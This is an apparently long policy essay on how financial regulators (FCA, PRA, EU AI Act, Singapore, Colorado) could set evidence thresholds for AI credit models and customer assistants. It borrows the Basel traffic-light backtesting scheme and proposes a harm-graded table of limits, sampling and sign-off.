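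Some of the FCA's expectations are fairly concrete. According to WilmerHale, the regulator treats data quality as a matter of conduct as well as a technical issue, and a firm risks enforcement if its decision-makers do not understand the limitations of the data behind a model. An executive at the lender would be in a weak position if they did not know that its October sample contained only about 60 conversations with customers in difficulty.

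The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets further expectations, but it formally applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles are to identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them properly, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they perform badly. A named senior manager has to take overall responsibility. The statement is broader than the US guidance because it also covers consequences such as breaking the law and damaging the bank's reputation, and it has no exemption for generative AI, but it doesn't set pass marks either.

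The FCA asked Sheldon Mills to review whether these rules can cope with more autonomous AI, and published his report on 6 July 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow, he found the framework sound but under strain. Holding managers personally responsible works well when AI helps a person decide, but is harder when the system acts largely alone. He suggested that clearer guidance on reasonable steps, supported by assurance tools and monitoring, would give firms more confidence. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the rules on senior managers and the Consumer Duty to stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

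Mills also recommended that the FCA use AI to supervise firms more continuously. That would make the lack of thresholds a bigger problem, because a supervisor that receives the lender's count of wrong fees every month has to know how many are cause for concern.

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published in October, cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. In an analysis carried by LawFuel, lawyers advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The regulator also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

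Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms. Enforcement would eventually show what counts as unreasonable, but the first manager penalised would learn the standard only after failing to meet it.

The November statement on agents is more specific. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls work in real time and under stress. The real-time requirement is demanding. A quarterly review of random conversations may be enough for an assistant that quotes fees, but an agent that sends payments can do most of its damage in an afternoon.

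Firms also have to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. If an agent asks the lender to move Ms Patel's payment date, the lender has to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what she has consented to and what the agent may do. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a technology company may need the FCA's authorisation once its agent moves money or arranges borrowing, whatever the company calls itself. The regulator also wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A lender could meet that demand with a short list of permitted actions.

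The UK government prefers this approach to a separate set of rules for AI. Its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the main difficulty is how accessible, consistent and practical the existing support is. A table of thresholds would fit that policy if the FCA published it as guidance on reasonable steps.

### The EU timetable

The EU's AI Act is more detailed about credit models. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. From 2 December 2027, the developer of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

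If the lender offered loans in Germany, it would count as both the developer and the user of its credit model. As a user, it would also have to assess how the model would affect applicants' fundamental rights before first using it. In most cases no outsider has to confirm any of this.

In 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking law and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. Banks can therefore reuse much of their existing paperwork, but they still have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means.

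As long as the assistant only answers questions, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are talking to an AI system. The lender would then need extensive documentation for the credit model, whose predictions it can check against repayments, but almost none for the assistant, which could fail to mention repayment help in thousands of conversations.

### Grading in Singapore and a number in Colorado

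The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that avoid this unevenness. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. An institution would list its uses of AI and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls on fairness, testing, human oversight and monitoring. These ratings are a good basis for deciding how much evidence to demand, although each institution would still set its own pass marks.

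A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. A rule on governance and documentation has applied to life insurers since 2023, and the state later extended it to car and health insurers. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a numerical test for life insurance. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates by race. If it found a statistically significant gap of 5 percentage points or more, it would have to investigate which inputs caused the gap.

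The draft sensibly used the number as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. Its weakness was that it required the gap to be statistically significant. Suppose an insurer has 300 white and 300 Black applicants, and in the long run its model approves 80% and 75% of them. The test would detect this gap only about 31% of the time. An insurer with few minority applicants could keep passing because it had too little data.

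### How bank regulators count exceptions

The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the world's main financial centres, introduced a much better-understood test in 1996. Each day, a bank with its own market risk model forecasts a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank counts the "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the forecast. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

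An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If exceptions are independent of one another, the chance of landing in each zone follows from the binomial formula:

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as claimed | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

One accurate model in nine therefore gets a yellow result by bad luck, and the test misses nearly half of the models with twice the claimed exception rate. The Committee knew this and made the consequences gradual. Under the original rules, five exceptions raised the bank's capital requirement for market risk by about 13%, and ten raised it by a third. A bank in the yellow zone could argue that it had been unlucky, but in the red zone the regulator would presume that something was wrong with the model.

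The test works because nobody has to judge whether an exception occurred. The bank compares two numbers, and a new result arrives every trading day. A bank can make exceptions rare by forecasting very large losses, but it must then hold more capital. Even so, Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien reported in 2002 that the forecasts of six large US banks were mostly too cautious. The count also treats a loss just above the forecast the same as one five times as large, and it detects a bad model only after the bank has lost money.

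Most ethical claims lack these advantages. Lenders have no daily figure for how many refused applicants would have repaid, and experts have to decide whether a customer needed to hear about repayment help. People also disagree about which gap between groups matters. And a lender can declare an easy target, such as 5 wrong fees in 1,000 conversations, without having to hold extra capital.

### The same test for wrong fees

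The claim about wrong fees is the most like a claim about trading losses, because reviewers can check the fees the assistant quoted against the fee table. Suppose the lender declares a rate of 1 wrong fee in 1,000 conversations, and reviewers read a random sample of 9,000 conversations every quarter. If the declared rate is correct, they should find about 9 wrong fees. A supervisor could treat up to 14 as green, 15 to 21 as yellow, and 22 or more as red.

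At the declared rate, the lender would leave the green zone in about 4% of quarters and reach the red zone in about 0.02%. If the true rate had doubled, the result would be green 21% of the time, yellow 59% and red 20%. This test misses fewer doubled rates than the Basel one because the expected number of failures is higher, 9 instead of 2.5. It takes 3,000 hours of reading a year, or roughly the work of two full-time reviewers.

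Over four quarters, an assistant that meets its declared rate has about a 16% chance of at least one yellow result, so supervisors should respond to a yellow result with questions, not a penalty. The lender would explain the increase and look for other affected customers. After a red result, staff would answer questions about fees until the lender had fixed and retested the assistant. The lender's own written case is stricter, since it stops the assistant from quoting fees once the result reaches 15.

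The supervisor could publish the declared rates to discourage lenders from choosing rates that are easy to meet. A reserve for refunds would discourage this much less, because 2,000 wrong fees at £13 per customer cost £26,000 a year, too little for any board to notice.

### Thresholds that follow the harm

A single limit for every kind of failure would be a mistake. Suppose the assistant wrongly says nothing about repayment help in 5% of the 40,000 conversations with customers in difficulty. That is also 2,000 failures a year, but if each costs the customer an average of £400 in charges and expensive borrowing, the total is £800,000, about thirty times the cost of the wrong fees. To keep the total down to £26,000, the assistant could fail in only 65 conversations a year, or 0.16%, which is too low a rate to measure when experts disagree about one case in five.

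A supervisor could instead grade its demands by how badly a single failure could hurt a customer and whether the firm could undo the harm. The table below is a proposal for what supervisors could reasonably demand, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Harm from one failure | Claim | Minimum evidence | Independence | Monitoring | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo, such as wrong opening hours | At most 1 failure in 100 | 300 random cases with no failures | A colleague outside the development team grades them | Complaints, and 300 cases a year | Product manager |
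| Moderate and repayable, such as a wrong fee | At most 1 in 1,000, both overall and for customers in difficulty | 3,000 random cases from all customers and 3,000 from those in difficulty, with no failures | The firm's own validators | 9,000 cases a quarter, with action at 15 and 22 failures | The responsible senior manager |
| Serious and hard to undo, such as an unfair refusal or silence about repayment help | A stated gap or failure rate, with reasons, and a comparison with staff | Results by group and a search for alternatives, or scenarios graded by experts | An outside auditor appointed by the board's audit committee | Monthly results by group, and new scenarios for each version | The senior manager, after the board has read the audit |
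| Severe and impossible to undo, such as sending a customer's savings to a fraudster | The system cannot take this action without a person's approval | Proof or exhaustive testing of the control, and attempts to get round it | An outside auditor who can read the code | A log of every action and an automatic stop | The chief executive, after telling the supervisor |

The evidence can include failures if the firm enlarges the sample before it sees any results.

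The bottom row does not use a failure rate because testing cannot establish one that is low enough, especially against fraudsters who search for weaknesses. A control that blocks payments to new accounts until an employee approves them is simple enough for an engineer to prove correct. The proof would cover only the control, because the employee might still approve a bad payment.

The limits in the first two rows are judgements, and a supervisor could defend 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000 for wrong fees about as well as 1 in 1,000. Even a rough limit would help the senior manager. If the FCA treated meeting the standard in the relevant row as a strong sign that she had taken reasonable steps, she would know how much checking is normally enough, which is what the lawyer David Rundle found missing from the October examples. She could do less if she had good reasons and wrote them down. Meeting the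 standard should not protect her if she knew of a harm it did not measure.

### Where this leaves the lender

The credit model belongs in the third row, because a refused applicant may lose a flat or a car and be unable to get it back. The gaps between groups in the example model's approvals and wrongful refusals are large enough to require a serious search for alternatives, though they do not prove that the model is unfair.

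The lender has tested 40 models. Under the cautious calculation that Hays, Laufer and colleagues proposed, that is too few to justify ending the search. A supervisor could reasonably let the lender keep using the model for six months while it extends the search and makes small loans to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. Banning the model at once would send about 800 applications each working day to loan officers, whose decisions may show gaps at least as large.

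The supervisor should grade the assistant task by task. For fees, the lender has 3,000 clean conversations from customers in general but still needs 3,000 from customers in difficulty.

Repayment help is in the third row. Suppose the assistant passes 71 of 100 unfamiliar pairs of scenarios and the lender's staff pass 78. The difference could be chance, but the lender has not shown that the assistant is as good as the staff it would replace. Until it does, staff should take the conversations in which customers seem to be in difficulty. Three people could handle the roughly 110 such conversations a day at ten minutes each. Some customers only hint at trouble and would not reach those three people, so reviewers would also have to look for missed cases among the assistant's other conversations.

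If the lender later turned the assistant into an agent, the grades would depend on what it could do. Moving a payment date is easy to undo, so it could share the second row with fees. Changing a customer's address belongs in the bottom row, because a fraudster could use the new address to take over her account. The grades would differ even though the assistant would use the same language model for both actions.

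### When staff make mistakes too

The best objection to these thresholds is that they could keep out systems better than those firms use now. Suppose the lender's staff quote the wrong fee in 1 conversation in 200, and the assistant does so in 1 in 500. The assistant fails the limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the lender replaces it with staff, the number of misinformed customers rises from 4,000 a year to 10,000, and all of them wait longer for an answer.

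A supervisor should therefore allow an exception in the first three rows when a firm can show that its system fails less often than the people it replaces. To do so, the firm would have to measure how often its staff are wrong. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, showing the difference in this example would take about 6,100 conversations handled by the assistant and as many handled by staff. The assistant should also fail less often than staff with customers in difficulty, because it may do better on average while repeating the same mistake with everyone who has missed a payment.

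The exception should have a time limit. Otherwise a firm with poorly trained staff could use them to justify a poor assistant for years.

### Borderline results and small lenders

A threshold can also look more exact than the evidence behind it. Suppose a lender must approve group B at no less than 0.85 times the rate for group A, and measures 0.86 from 1,000 applicants in each group. The 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.90, so the lender cannot tell whether the true ratio meets the threshold. If the whole interval must be above 0.85, the lender needs about 7,000 applicants per group.

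The supervisor must decide in advance what an unclear result means. If the test is how often customers are told a wrong fee, the firm should have to show that it meets the limit, because it can always read more conversations. If the test concerns a small ethnic group, there may never be 7,000 applicants, and requiring that many would make it impossible to approve any model. The lender should then report the range, combine several years of data and have an auditor read a sample of refusals. The Basel Committee's cut-offs of 5 and 10 are somewhat arbitrary too, but it published how often they would be wrong, and any supervisor that sets a threshold should do the same.

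Small firms can fairly complain that the checking takes up too much of their time. A lender with 20,000 conversations a year needs the same 3,000 error-free conversations as a lender with 2 million, so it would have to read 15% of its conversations. A supervisor could instead let the small lender show that its error rate is no higher than 1 in 100, which takes 300 conversations and 25 hours. At most 200 of its customers a year would then get a wrong fee, compared with 2,000 at the larger lender under the 3,000-conversation test.

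However, each customer of the small lender would then face up to ten times the risk. That may be acceptable for wrong fees if the lender repays what people lose, but not for unfair refusals. The $30 billion threshold in the US guidance is simple to apply, but wrongly refusing someone a loan does them just as much harm when the bank is small.

Sharing the work is better where possible. Twenty small lenders that rent the same assistant could jointly pay for one large test of how it handles fee questions. Each would then test only its own fee table and instructions. The FCA could not do this work for them through AI Live Testing at its present scale, because it planned for only about 5 to 10 firms in each of two groups (FCA, 2025).

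### Passing the test without helping the customer

Thresholds encourage box-ticking, and no design will fully prevent it. A lender that meets a limit of 1 wrong fee in 1,000 has little reason to aim for 1 in 2,000. It may also move its best people to whatever the supervisor measures and neglect the rest, such as whether a worried customer understood the answer.

The supervisor can make this harder by keeping part of the test secret. It could write 100 pairs of hardship scenarios, change them every year so that firms cannot train their assistants on them, and send them through the channel customers use. It could also add fees known to be wrong to the ones reviewers check, to test whether the reported count was too low.

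The FCA may not have the specialists these checks would require. It could begin with wrong fees, where failures are easiest to count. For the first year, firms would report their samples and failures, along with their staff's error rate, and face no penalty for a high figure. The FCA would then know how often assistants and staff make mistakes before it decided whether 1 in 1,000 was too strict or too lenient.
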